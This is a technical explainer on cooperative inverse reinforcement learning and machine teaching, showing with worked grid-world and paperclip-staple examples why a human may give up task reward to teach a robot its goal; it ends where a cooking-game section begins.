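# Why human-robot cooperation can reward actions that are not optimal for the task

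## Task-optimal actions, inferred rewards and the shared-reward game

When a person and a robot work on the same task, often only the person knows the goal, and the robot has to learn it from what the person does. Each of the person's actions then both advances the task and changes what the robot takes the goal to be. An action that is slower or otherwise worse for the task can be the better choice if the robot learns enough from it.

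*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduces the problem with the example of making coffee. Someone in a hurry fills the machine, presses a button and walks off with the cup, which is a good way to make coffee but doesn't teach anyone else well. A person who wants a robot to take over the job would do better to accept a delay and explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is, and demonstrate what to do when the pot has stood too long on the hot plate. The robot might add to the delay by asking what the button with the steam symbol does, or by trying to make a cup itself, even if the first results are undrinkable.

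### Efficiency on a small grid

A kitchen floor divided into a three-by-three grid is enough to define "efficient" precisely. The person stands in the middle of the bottom row, with the coffee machine in the top left corner and the kettle in the top right.

The *state* is the cell where the person stands. An *action* is a step to a neighbouring cell, so the first step can go left, up or right. The *reward* is a number that scores each step. Here an ordinary step scores −1, a step into either bottom corner scores −2 because the floor there is wet, and arriving at the machine for the drink the person wants scores 10. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *value* of a policy in a given state is the average total reward for following it from there. Most models also multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each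 step of delay; here γ is 1. The states, actions, rewards and discount factor, together with the probabilities of moving from state to state, make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of choice over many steps.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the usual definition of an optimal action. Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An action is optimal in s if no other action there has a higher Q*. It is *task-optimal* if it is optimal when we ignore its effect on the beliefs of anyone watching.

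Suppose the person wants coffee. Stepping up leaves two more ordinary steps, for a total of 10 − 3 = 7. Stepping left also leaves two more, but the wet corner lowers the total to 6. Stepping right subtracts 2 and leaves four more steps, for a total of 10 − 2 − 4 = 4. If the person wants tea, the totals for left and right swap. The last two columns below give the probability of each step for a person who chooses well but imperfectly, using a formula explained later.

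| First step | Q* if coffee | Q* if tea | Probability if coffee | Probability if tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 7 | 7 | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| Left | 6 | 4 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Right | 4 | 6 | 0.035 | 0.259 |

Moving up is task-optimal for both drinks. A second step up is also efficient for both, since it ends in the top middle cell, one step from either machine. A person who walks efficiently can therefore unintentionally leave an onlooker unsure which drink they want until the last step.

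### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the standard way to infer what someone wants from what they do. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

Inferring a reward is difficult because many rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose the person walks up, up and left to the coffee machine. A reward of 10 for coffee explains the route, and so does a reward of 20. So does a dry floor, on which the left-hand route would have been just as good. A reward of zero for everything also explains it, since every route is then equally good. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy and address it with heuristics that favour a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal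 Demonstrator* (2026) still has to add constraints to exclude constant rewards, which fit any demonstration and cannot distinguish it from worse behaviour.

More data helps only up to a point. Skalse and Abate work out exactly what remains unknown when the observer has the person's whole policy, with a probability for every action in every state. Under the most common model of imperfect choice, two kinds of change to the reward leave the behaviour unchanged. One is potential shaping, which attaches a number to each state and adds the (discounted) change in that number to the reward for each step. The other redistributes reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same. Both preserve the ranking of all policies, so they do no harm as long as the environment stays the same. If the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, the ranking is no longer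 guaranteed to hold, and the inferred reward can be as far from the truth as their measure allows. This should concern anyone building an assistant whose abilities differ from its user's.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, respond to the ambiguity by keeping many candidate rewards in play and giving each a probability. Let θ, the *reward parameter*, stand for whatever fixes what the person wants; on the kitchen floor it has two values, coffee and tea. The robot's *belief* is its probability distribution over the values of θ. To update a belief by Bayes' rule, the robot needs to know how likely each action would be under each θ, and the usual assumption is

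P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q*(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′; θ)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. A person who chooses this way is *Boltzmann-rational*, with rationality β. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. As β grows, the person picks the best action more and more reliably.

The formula has a long history in economics and machine learning. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) derives a choice rule of the same exponential form in two ways. In one, the person maximises reward plus a random shock to each option, hidden from the observer. In the other, the person earns a bonus for being unpredictable. When their scales match, the two accounts produce identical behaviour, so no record of choices could distinguish them.

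Now the update. The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in coffee, takes β to be 1, and sees the person step left. The table gives that step a probability of 0.259 if the goal is coffee and 0.035 if it is tea, so the new belief in coffee is

0.5 × 0.259 / (0.5 × 0.259 + 0.5 × 0.035) ≈ 0.88.

Had the person stepped up, which is optimal for the task, both probabilities would have been 0.705 and the belief would have stayed at 0.5. The step left is worse for the task but shifts the belief strongly toward coffee. The robot makes this inference without considering that the person might be teaching it. It treats the step left as a mistake, one that is about seven times more likely from someone who wants coffee. A robot that assumed perfect optimality could not make this inference, because the step left would have probability zero under both goals.

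All of this assumes that people act near-optimally for the task. Ramachandran and Amir state explicitly that the person is trying to maximise total reward and follows a fixed policy that does not change with what happened earlier. Skalse and Abate prove that if the Boltzmann model is wrong only about β, the inferred reward still ranks every policy correctly, and that this holds for no other mistake about how behaviour comes from reward. If the inferred reward only has to identify the best policies, the model also works for any person who gives every action some chance and whose most likely actions are the optimal ones. Someone who regularly steps left on purpose does not meet even this weaker condition. A robot that considers only coffee and tea still guesses correctly, but one that considered every possible reward and saw the same step day after day would conclude that the person likes wet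 floors.

### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in having a helpful robot run IRL and then pursue whatever reward it finds. The first is that a robot that infers a person's desire for coffee and adopts it will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective to maximise reward *for the human*, whatever that turns out to be, so that learning only makes it better at doing so. The second flaw, which the kitchen floor example exposes, is that IRL assumes the person is performing the task efficiently while the robot looks on. This rules out explaining, showing and asking.

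Their remedy is to put both parties into one game, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Recent papers, among them *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), more often use the name *assistance game*. A CIRL game has these parts:

- S, the set of world states.
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions.
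- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, and R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward for a state and a pair of actions when the parameter is θ.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probability distribution from which chance draws the starting state and θ.
- γ, the discount factor.

The parameter can be anything that encodes a goal. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) suggest that for a coding assistant, it could be the set of tests that the finished program should pass.

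The game begins with a random draw of s₀ and θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀ and so agree on the prior probability of each θ. In each round, both see the state, choose their actions, and see what the other did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the two act at the same time, while Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, let the human go first so that the robot can respond within the round. The robot's policy depends on the history of states and actions, which does not include rewards. If the robot could observe its rewards, it could often infer θ from them and would not need to interpret the human's behavior.

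Both players receive the same payoff, the expected discounted sum of R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) over the whole interaction. Economists study a related problem in which an employer has to design incentives for an employee who has their own desires. The robot in a CIRL game has no desires of its own, so every failure to help comes from its lack of information.

The payoff gives the human a reason to teach, even though it has no explicit term for teaching or learning. The human's total reward depends partly on the robot's later actions, which depend on the belief the robot has formed by observing the human. Each human action can therefore affect the total both directly, through the task, and indirectly, through the robot's later behaviour. A human who maximises the total has to weigh both effects.

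The same sum gives the robot a reason to learn. It earns R at the true θ and chooses better the more it knows about θ, so it can be worth giving up some reward now for an observation that improves later choices. In research on optimal teaching, the learner's progress is itself the objective, whereas here, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, efficient learning emerges from playing the game well. A lesson is therefore a bad move if it gives up more reward than the robot's better help adds.

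The kitchen floor example can show this if the robot also has an action to take. The robot now stands beside the switches for the coffee machine and the kettle, and can turn on one of them after the person's first step. The right switch saves the person a wait, which adds 4 to the reward both players share, and the wrong switch adds nothing. The person wants coffee, and the robot updates its belief as before, with β at 1.

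If the person steps up, the robot's belief stays at 0.5 and it picks the right switch half the time, so the expected total is 7 + 2 = 9. If the person steps left, the belief rises to 0.88, the robot turns on the coffee machine, and the total is 6 + 4 = 10. Stepping left is therefore worse than stepping up for the task alone but better for the pair over the whole interaction, so calling it "suboptimal" is confusing unless one says which is meant. Crossing the wet corner lowers the task reward by 1, while the clear signal doubles the chance of getting the right switch, so crossing is better only if the help is worth more than 2.

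The robot can use the same calculation to decide whether to ask "coffee or tea?" After an uninformative step up, it earns 2 on average by guessing and would earn 4 if it knew the goal, so asking is better than guessing whenever the interruption reduces the reward by less than 2.

Stepping left here is a *best response*, the policy that earns the most when the other player's policy is fixed. In this case the other player is a robot that assumes near-optimal behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best response to such a robot can differ from an *expert demonstration*, which maximises reward as if no robot were learning from it. But the human and robot may earn more by choosing their policies together. Suppose they agree beforehand that up means coffee and right means tea. Then coffee earns 7 + 4 = 11 and tea earns 6 + 4 = 10, an average of 10.5 if the two drinks are equally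 likely. Stepping towards the drink every time averages 10.

The agreement works because a step has no fixed meaning. Lazarski and Fisac stress that the robot's update depends on the human's entire policy, including what the human would have done under other goals. Moving up was uninformative when everyone did it, but it identifies coffee drinkers once tea drinkers stop doing it. The opposite code, with left for coffee and up for tea, works equally well, so if the person used one code and the robot the other, the robot would infer the wrong drink. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the optimal pair of policies as the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, and they reduce finding it to a single-agent planning problem. They also acknowledge that real people and robots will not have settled on a joint policy in advance.

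### The hidden-goal model

The idea of an assistant that helps with a goal it cannot see predates CIRL. Fern and Tadepalli introduced the hidden-goal Markov decision process in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, and Fern, Natarajan and colleagues developed it at length in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). A user picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The assistant sees the world and the user's actions, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant tries to maximise total reward from the user's point of view. Much of the CIRL game is already in this model, including the hidden goal, the common reward, and an assistant that has to infer the goal before it can help.

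The difference is that Fern and colleagues' tuple includes π, the user's policy, alongside the states, goals, actions and rewards. This policy "need not be optimal in any sense". It gives probabilities for the user's actions in each state under each goal, and the assistant plans around it, treating the user as part of the environment. Fern and colleagues allow for actions that communicate, but only as part of a policy that the modeller has written down or estimated beforehand. The user never compares actions by what the assistant would learn from them, and so has no motive to teach in this model.

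Suppose a user on the kitchen floor wants coffee and chooses the first step according to the probabilities in the table. The user steps up about 70% of the time, which leaves the robot unsure what the user wants, steps left about 25% of the time, and occasionally steps right, which misleads the robot. If the rest of the walk is efficient, the total reward averages about 9.1. A user who deliberately steps left gets 10 with the same robot.

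## Demonstrations that give up reward in order to teach

The person on the kitchen floor was teaching the robot while they worked on a shared task. The reward lost and gained by teaching is easier to separate when the person gives a demonstration first and the robot then works alone. Roboticists call this apprenticeship learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model it as a CIRL game with a learning phase, in which human and robot take turns, and a deployment phase, in which only the robot acts. In their main example, which is small enough to solve by hand, the human can do better by giving a demonstration that is not optimal for the task.

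### Paperclips and staples

The human and the robot are making paperclips and staples. The human goes first and makes two staples, one of each item, or two paperclips. Written as (paperclips, staples), these actions are (0,2), (1,1) and (2,0). The robot then chooses (0,90), (50,50) or (90,0). Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, and both players receive the total value of everything they make as their reward. The human knows θ, but the robot knows only that it lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

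The robot makes 100 items if it makes both paperclips and staples, and 90 if it makes only one kind. The human makes two items either way. So a human who is nearly indifferent between paperclips and staples gains nothing by making one of each, but would like the robot to make both.

The robot moves last, after watching the human. If its belief about θ then has mean m, a paperclip is worth m on average and a staple 1 − m. So 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), 50 of each item are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 90m. Fifty of each is best when m lies between 4/9 and 5/9. Only the mean of the belief matters, so a robot that is certain θ is 0.5 makes 50 of each, and so does a robot that thinks θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The second robot knows that it is making the wrong batch, since 90 of the right item would be worth 90. But it doesn't know which item is right, and a guess would earn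 only 45 on average.

In Theorem 2, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state more generally that the robot's optimal policy in the deployment phase maximises reward for the mean θ under its belief. This holds because the reward is linear in θ. With a nonlinear reward, the robot would have to average the rewards themselves. The result also depends on the robot learning nothing more. If it could still ask a question, the spread of its belief would affect its choice, because an answer is more useful to a robot that is very unsure.

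Now suppose the human gives an expert demonstration, maximising the worth of their own two items. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. The expert makes staples when θ is below 0.5 and paperclips when it is above. At exactly 0.5 all three actions tie, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the expert make one of each. A robot that expects this behaviour and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. The mean is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. It makes 90 paperclips if it sees two paperclips, and 50 of each item if it sees one of each.

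A human who knows how the robot will react can add up the whole payoff before choosing.

| Human makes | Robot then makes | Total worth | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

Making two staples and making one of each give the same total when 92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, making one of each and making two paperclips give the same total at θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. When θ is between these values, the human should make one of each, whereas an expert would do so only at exactly 0.5.

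When θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and a paperclip and a staple together are worth 1.00, so the human gives up 0.02 by making one of each. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.90. The robot's output improves by 4.10, and the team gains 4.08 net.

Averaging over all values of θ shows how much teaching is worth before anyone knows what the human wants.

- With expert demonstrations, the total is 92 times the larger of θ and 1 − θ. The larger of the two averages 3/4, so the total averages 92 × 3/4 = 69.00.
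- With teaching, the values of θ below 41/92 contribute the integral of 92(1 − θ) from 0 to 41/92, which is 41 − 41²/184 ≈ 31.864. The values above 51/92 contribute the same. The interval between them has width 10/92 and contributes 51 × 10/92 ≈ 5.543. The sum is about 69.27.
- If the robot knew θ, the human could go back to making whichever item is worth more, for an average of 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. The robot would make 50 of each whenever θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, and its output would average 180 × (4/9 − 8/81) + 50/9 ≈ 67.78. The total is about 69.28.

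The average gain from teaching is only 0.27, partly because θ falls in the middle interval 11% of the time. Still, this is about 98% of what the pair would gain if the robot already knew θ.

All of this gain comes from the change in the human's behaviour. A literal robot, which assumes the human is just doing the task, takes one of each to mean θ is exactly 0.5. A pragmatic robot, which knows the human is teaching, takes it to mean θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. The mean is 0.5 either way, so both robots make 50 of each. After two staples, the literal robot's mean is 0.25 and the pragmatic robot's is 0.22, and both make 90 staples. The robot has no reason to act differently once it understands the human's policy, so the two policies are best responses to each other. On the kitchen floor, by contrast, the best code worked only if the robot gave a new meaning to a step up.

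The example's result still holds if the robot allows for human mistakes. This matters because the literal robot expects to see one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5, which has probability zero under the uniform prior, so its reaction depends on how the expert breaks a tie. A Boltzmann-rational human is equally likely to make one of each at θ and at 1 − θ, so by symmetry the robot's mean for θ stays at 0.5 after it sees one of each. With β = 1, seeing two staples lowers the mean to about 0.36, and the robot still makes 90 staples. The robot's three reactions are therefore the same as before, and so is the human's best response.

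### When a worse demonstration pays

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claim in Theorem 3 that, in some apprenticeship games, the human's best response to a robot that best responds to expert demonstrations is not an expert demonstration. In their notation, br(br(π^E)) ≠ π^E, where π^E is the expert's policy and br(π) is the best response to a policy π. In a published review for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2016), one reviewer complained that the proof was not mathematically sound. But the theorem is only that such games exist, so a single example is enough to prove it, and the totals in the table above provide one.

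The comparison behind the example applies much more widely. Let r(a; θ) be the reward from the demonstration a itself, and let V(b; θ) be the later reward, at the true θ, from a robot that acts on the belief b. Write E for the expert demonstration. The human should prefer a to E when

r(E; θ) − r(a; θ) < V(b after a; θ) − V(b after E; θ).

The left side is the immediate loss, and the right side is the improvement in the robot's later decisions. Both sides use the true θ, which the human knows, so a demonstration that improves the robot's decisions on average over all possible humans may still be the wrong choice for this one. At θ = 0.2, for example, a human who makes one of each gives up 0.6 in immediate reward and leads the robot to make a batch worth 50 instead of one worth 72.

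The more the robot's later work matters, the more reward the human should give up. If the robot's batches were a tenth as large, at (0,9), (5,5) and (9,0), the human would be indifferent when 11(1 − θ) = 6, and the teaching interval would shrink to between 5/11 and 6/11. As the batches grow, the interval approaches 4/9 to 5/9. It never gets wider, because outside that range the human does not want the robot to mix.

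Another reviewer asked whether the result depends on the human and the robot having different actions, and in this game it does. If the robot had to choose among (0,90), (45,45) and (90,0), the human's options multiplied by 45, making 45 of each would never be worth more than making 90 of the preferred item, and the robot could learn everything it needs from the expert's choice. The same is true if the human chooses from the robot's original options, because an expert would then make 50 of each in exactly the cases where the robot should. The incentive to teach comes from differences between the choice the human faces now and the one the robot will face later, which can arise from different abilities or different starting positions.

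The incentive disappears if the robot has nothing left to decide or if all its remaining options are equally good, because the right side of the inequality is then zero. It also disappears if the robot will choose correctly despite any remaining uncertainty about θ. For example, when θ = 0.2 and the human makes two staples, the robot believes that θ could be anything from 0 to 0.5, but it still makes the right batch.

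The human also has no incentive to give up reward if they can tell the robot θ directly without losing any. They would say "θ is 0.49" and then make two staples. In the office-supplies game, this would raise the average total reward by less than 0.01 compared with teaching by demonstration, because the robot has only three batches to choose from and the human has three possible demonstrations to indicate which one to make. Telling the robot θ would help far more if the robot had hundreds of options.

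In practice, people often can't state θ. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, study novices who teach a robot arm by scoring its movements. They explain that a teacher can't simply hand over the parameters because the true reward is often hard to define, or the teacher knows it only implicitly. Someone may recognise a well-loaded dishwasher without being able to say how much each gap between plates matters. When a CIRL game assumes that the human knows θ, this should be taken to mean that the human can judge outcomes and choose accordingly, not that they can write θ down. Explanations also take time and can be misunderstood, so the game should treat explaining as another action with drawbacks and compare it with a demonstration in the same way.

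Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach the robot quickly, even if those demonstrations earn less reward. They derive this prediction about people from a model in which the human calculates perfectly, but Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, did find that participants changed their demonstrations when asked to teach. The prediction is a problem for designers who assume that users will give expert demonstrations, because the way the robot learns gives users a reason not to.

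### Longer tasks

A demonstration in the office-supplies game is a single choice among three. If the demonstration were a path of many steps, the human would have to work out what the robot would infer from each possible path and how it would then behave. Solving this exactly means planning over the robot's beliefs as well as positions in the world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a shortcut that works when the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights θ.

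A feature is some measurable property of a state, such as closeness to a certain landmark. Adding up each feature along a path τ gives the path's feature counts, φ(τ), and the reward for the path is φ(τ)·θ. Two policies with the same average feature counts earn the same reward whatever θ is. A common kind of IRL therefore looks for a reward whose predicted feature counts match the ones in the demonstration. Let φ_θ be the counts that this robot expects, on average, from someone whose weights are θ. To lead the robot to the true θ, the human should show it a path with counts close to φ_θ. The rule for an instructive demonstration is to choose the path τ that maximises

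φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward earned during the demonstration. The second penalizes the squared difference between the counts the human shows and the counts the robot associates with θ, and η sets the weight of this penalty. When η = 0, the rule produces an expert demonstration.

In a made-up example, a demonstration lasts ten steps, standing at place A earns 1 per step, standing at place B earns 0.8, and walking between them takes no time. The expert spends all ten steps at A and earns 10. The robot, however, expects a person with these preferences to be a little erratic and to spend an average of six steps at A and four at B. The expert's path differs from this by four steps at each place, so the squared mismatch is 16 + 16 = 32, and with η = 0.05 the path scores 10 − 0.05 × 32 = 8.4. Seven steps at A and three at B earn 9.4 with a mismatch of 2, for a score of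 9.3, the highest possible. The human gives up 0.6 of reward to show the robot that B is also good.

The mismatch is a proxy for *regret*, the reward the robot loses by acting on the θ it inferred instead of the true one. The human cares about regret, but computing it for every candidate path would require solving the robot's learning and planning problems each time. The squared mismatch takes much less computation, but it treats all errors in the counts as equally serious, including those that would never change what the robot does.

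Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated grid. In the first half of each run, the human steers the robot along a path that starts in the middle of the map. In the second half, the robot starts from a random cell and steers itself. Human and robot control the same body with the same moves, but the robot may be in a part of the map that the demonstration never reached. The reward features measure closeness to various points, and each feature's weight is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. In their illustrated example, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, and the robot learns little besides where that spot is. The instructive path visits both areas of high reward, and the robot infers a reward from it that is much closer to the true one.

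They drew 500 sets of weights at random, with either 3 or 10 features, and compared the two kinds of demonstration on each. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL, a feature-matching method that assumes a noisily optimal human. They measured the robot's regret, the distance between the true and inferred rewards, and the divergence between the paths that the two rewards predict. They analysed the three measures separately because the correlations between them were loose. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three, with F statistics above 962 and p below 0.0001. For reward distance and path divergence, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, which they took to suggest that fewer features are easier to teach.

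An F statistic compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them. A value above 962 means that the advantage was very consistent across the 500 rewards, but it doesn't measure how large the advantage was in reward. More importantly, the humans were simulated. A program computed both kinds of demonstration, and for the instructive ones it used the robot's features and learning algorithm and a value of η tuned in advance. The experiment therefore shows that this robot would learn more from a well-informed teacher, but not whether people can teach this way. Two of the NIPS reviewers raised the lack of real data or wondered about the model's practical value. Another comment was about whether the expert did badly because it could show only one path. An expert who could start from several places would reveal more of the map without giving up any reward, so at least some of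 the advantage may come from this restriction.

A follow-up experiment varied β, the parameter for how rational the robot expects the human to be. Regret was lowest at intermediate values. At β = 0, the robot assumes that people move at random, so it can learn nothing from a demonstration. At very high β, it assumes that they always take the best path. Many values of θ have the same best path, so the human can't show the robot which of them is correct. Teaching works best when the robot expects a moderate amount of noise, because it then expects people to take some detours more often under one value of θ than another, even if both have the same best path.

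Lazarski and Fisac have since worked out how much a single efficient action can reveal to a robot that expects near-perfect rationality. Suppose an action is optimal under both the true goal and a rival goal. There are k equally good optimal actions under the true goal and m under the rival, with m at least as large as k. If the robot's beliefs in the two goals were b and b′ before the action, then as β grows its belief in the true goal approaches

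m b / (m b + k b′).

With k = 1, m = 2 and a prior belief of 0.25 in the true goal, the formula gives 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, and assuming greater rationality cannot raise the belief further. When k and m are equal, as with the step up on the kitchen floor, the belief does not change. Under Theorem 3, departing from expert behaviour can be worthwhile, and this formula identifies one situation in which efficient behaviour leaves considerable room for improvement.

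Lazarski and Fisac also prove that, in a class of games where actions can separate the goals within one time step, a single round of best responses starting from ordinary IRL reaches an optimal equilibrium. Much the same happens in the office-supplies game. After the human responds to the literal robot, neither player has a reason to change strategy again, even though the robot has learned only which batch to make, not θ itself.

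### When learning is the whole objective

Research on *machine teaching* (optimal or algorithmic teaching in older papers) also addresses which examples a teacher should choose. The usual goal is to find the smallest set of examples that will teach a given learner the target, rather than to maximize shared reward.

The office-supplies game shows how much this can matter. With three actions available, a human who wants to leave the robot as little uncertainty about θ as possible should divide the range of θ into thirds, making two staples below 1/3, one staple and one paperclip between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips above 2/3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same rule to illustrate how the robot updates its belief. Here is how this rule compares with the other two policies if the robot knows which one the human is following.

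| Human's policy | Makes one of each if θ is | Average width of the range left for θ | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstration | exactly 0.5 | 0.50 | 69.00 |
| Best response | from 41/92 to 51/92 | 0.41 | 69.27 |
| Most informative | from 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.33 | 68.11 |

The most informative policy earns less reward than not teaching. At θ = 0.4, the human makes one of each and the robot responds with 50 of each, for a total reward of 51. If the human had made two staples instead, the total would have been 55.2. On average the robot learns more about θ, but it makes worse use of what it learns because the boundaries at 1/3 and 2/3 are unrelated to the decision it faces.

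In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) applied optimal teaching to IRL. Their learner represents the reward as a weighted sum of features and rules out any weights that conflict with the demonstrations. If the teacher takes action a in state s, the learner infers that a is at least as good there as every alternative, so each alternative gives an inequality that the weights must satisfy. To measure the remaining uncertainty, the teaching algorithm samples weights at random and counts how many satisfy all the inequalities. It repeatedly adds whichever demonstration reduces this count the most.

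The informative demonstrations are those in which the teacher's route is only slightly better than the alternative. Suppose that crossing a dark square may carry a larger penalty than crossing a light one. A teacher who walks around one dark square by way of two light ones shows that the dark penalty is at least twice the light one. If the detour takes nine light squares, the dark penalty must be at least nine times as large. In one of Cakmak and Lopes's tasks, where the dark penalty is ten times the light one, the algorithm starts its single demonstration near the point where a long light route is only just better than a short dark one. With randomly chosen demonstrations, the learner needed about 16 times as many on one map, and about 8 times as many on the other, to perform as well as it did with the algorithm's choices.

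In all of these demonstrations, the teacher follows the optimal policy. The algorithm chooses where a path starts and which path to show if several are equally good, but it never chooses a worse path to convey more information. Even in Cakmak and Lopes's study of 80 people, the software drew the optimal path from whichever square a participant clicked, so participants could not give up reward to teach. Their results show how much a good choice of situation can achieve. They also suggest that if the human can start somewhere more revealing without losing reward, there may be little reason to act inefficiently. On the kitchen floor, the person could have started in the top middle cell, where the first efficient step already reveals the drink.

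In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2019) aim to teach the behaviour a reward produces rather than the reward itself. Many rewards lead to the same optimal policy, and a robot that finds any non-constant one of them will act correctly. So the teacher needs only enough demonstrations to narrow the candidates down to the rewards under which the teacher's policy is optimal. This set has one flat boundary for each non-redundant inequality. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), lists the boundaries, discards the redundant ones, and repeatedly picks the demonstration that establishes the most remaining boundaries.

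They also found a flaw in measuring uncertainty by volume. If a teacher shows two equally good actions in the same state, the learner concludes that the two actions have exactly equal value. The reward weights that satisfy this equation form a flat slice with no volume, so Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm stops, even though the slice may contain many different rewards. On 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight features, the volume method with ten million samples took almost three hours and chose 8.45 state-action pairs on average, which left the robot acting wrongly in 18.6% of states. SCOT chose 17.16 pairs in about a second, and the robot acted wrongly in 0.7% of states.

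Brown and Niekum point out that the CIRL paper does not address their problem of finding the minimum number of demonstrations. SCOT, in turn, has no way to skip a lesson whose benefit doesn't justify the teaching cost. They note that this cost could reflect the expense or danger of each demonstration. If it measured lost task reward and inefficient demonstrations were allowed, their problem would be closer to the human's in a CIRL game. But their teacher would still have to bring the robot's loss below a fixed threshold at the lowest teaching cost, whereas a CIRL human can accept a larger loss if removing it would sacrifice more reward than it saves.

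Later algorithms let the teacher respond to the learner. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) describes a teacher that observes the learner's current policy before each demonstration and picks the path that will move the learner's parameters closest to the target. The paper also calculates an ideal demonstration, which would take the learner to the target in a single update. The teacher can't always give this demonstration, because this method also permits only paths that the optimal policy would produce. The guarantee of fast learning therefore depends on some permitted path coming close enough to the ideal. A teacher who was free to act inefficiently would have more paths to choose from, but the inefficient ones would earn less reward.

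A teacher cannot realistically observe a learner's whole policy when the learner is a person or an unfamiliar machine. In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2023), the teacher sees only one attempt per round, from a starting point it selects. The teacher runs IRL on these attempts to estimate what the learner currently takes the goal to be, then picks a demonstration to correct the learner. The teacher and the learner therefore both infer a reward from behaviour. This setup drops the office-supplies calculation's assumption that the human already knows exactly how the robot will react.

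The latest work in this line goes beyond demonstrations in a single environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares demonstrations with three other kinds of feedback: choosing the better of two paths, correcting a path, and stopping the robot. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations leave the least ambiguity about the reward, because each one implies that the path shown is better than all the alternatives. With unlimited feedback, pairwise choices leave the least ambiguity, because they can rank any two paths, including two bad ones. A teacher who has time for only a few lessons therefore has good reason to demonstrate, even if other kinds of feedback are available.

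Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if no possible path through it exposes some relevant difference. A demonstrator there cannot teach a preference that depends on that difference, however much reward it gives up. The paper's algorithm extends SCOT by choosing the most informative environments first, then the feedback within them. On simulated grids, it reduced regret to zero in layouts the learner had never seen, while the same amount of feedback spread evenly across environments left substantial regret.

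These teachers mostly assume that the learner takes each demonstration as ordinary efficient behaviour. Brown and Niekum also built a learner that interprets demonstrations as teaching. Their Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL scores each candidate reward by how well it explains the demonstrations as efficient behaviour and by how close they come to SCOT's best lesson for that reward. The learner can then also draw conclusions from lessons the teacher did not give. In a small example with three colours of cell, one demonstration fits four different policies, and ordinary Bayesian IRL rates them equally likely. The new learner favours the policy for which this demonstration is the best lesson, because a good teacher with other preferences would have shown a different path.

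They tested it on a simulated task of moving balls to one of four bins, with 50 randomly generated sets of preferences. The learner built to treat the demonstrations as teaching needed fewer SCOT demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL. Treating the human's action as teaching made no difference in the office-supplies game, because both readings of the action led to the same batch. It helped here because the choice of demonstration gave information beyond how efficient the demonstration was.

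## Signalling during a shared task

In the office-supplies game, the human finished teaching before the robot made anything. When the two work at the same time, the human has to signal through the job, by choosing which part to do next or by leaving a part undone.

### The cooking game

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) studies a human and a robot who prepare a meal together. A sandwich needs one unit of meat, two of bread and no tomatoes. Soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. In each turn, both can prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. Both earn 1 if they produce the dish the human wants and 0 otherwise, but the human can't name the dish.

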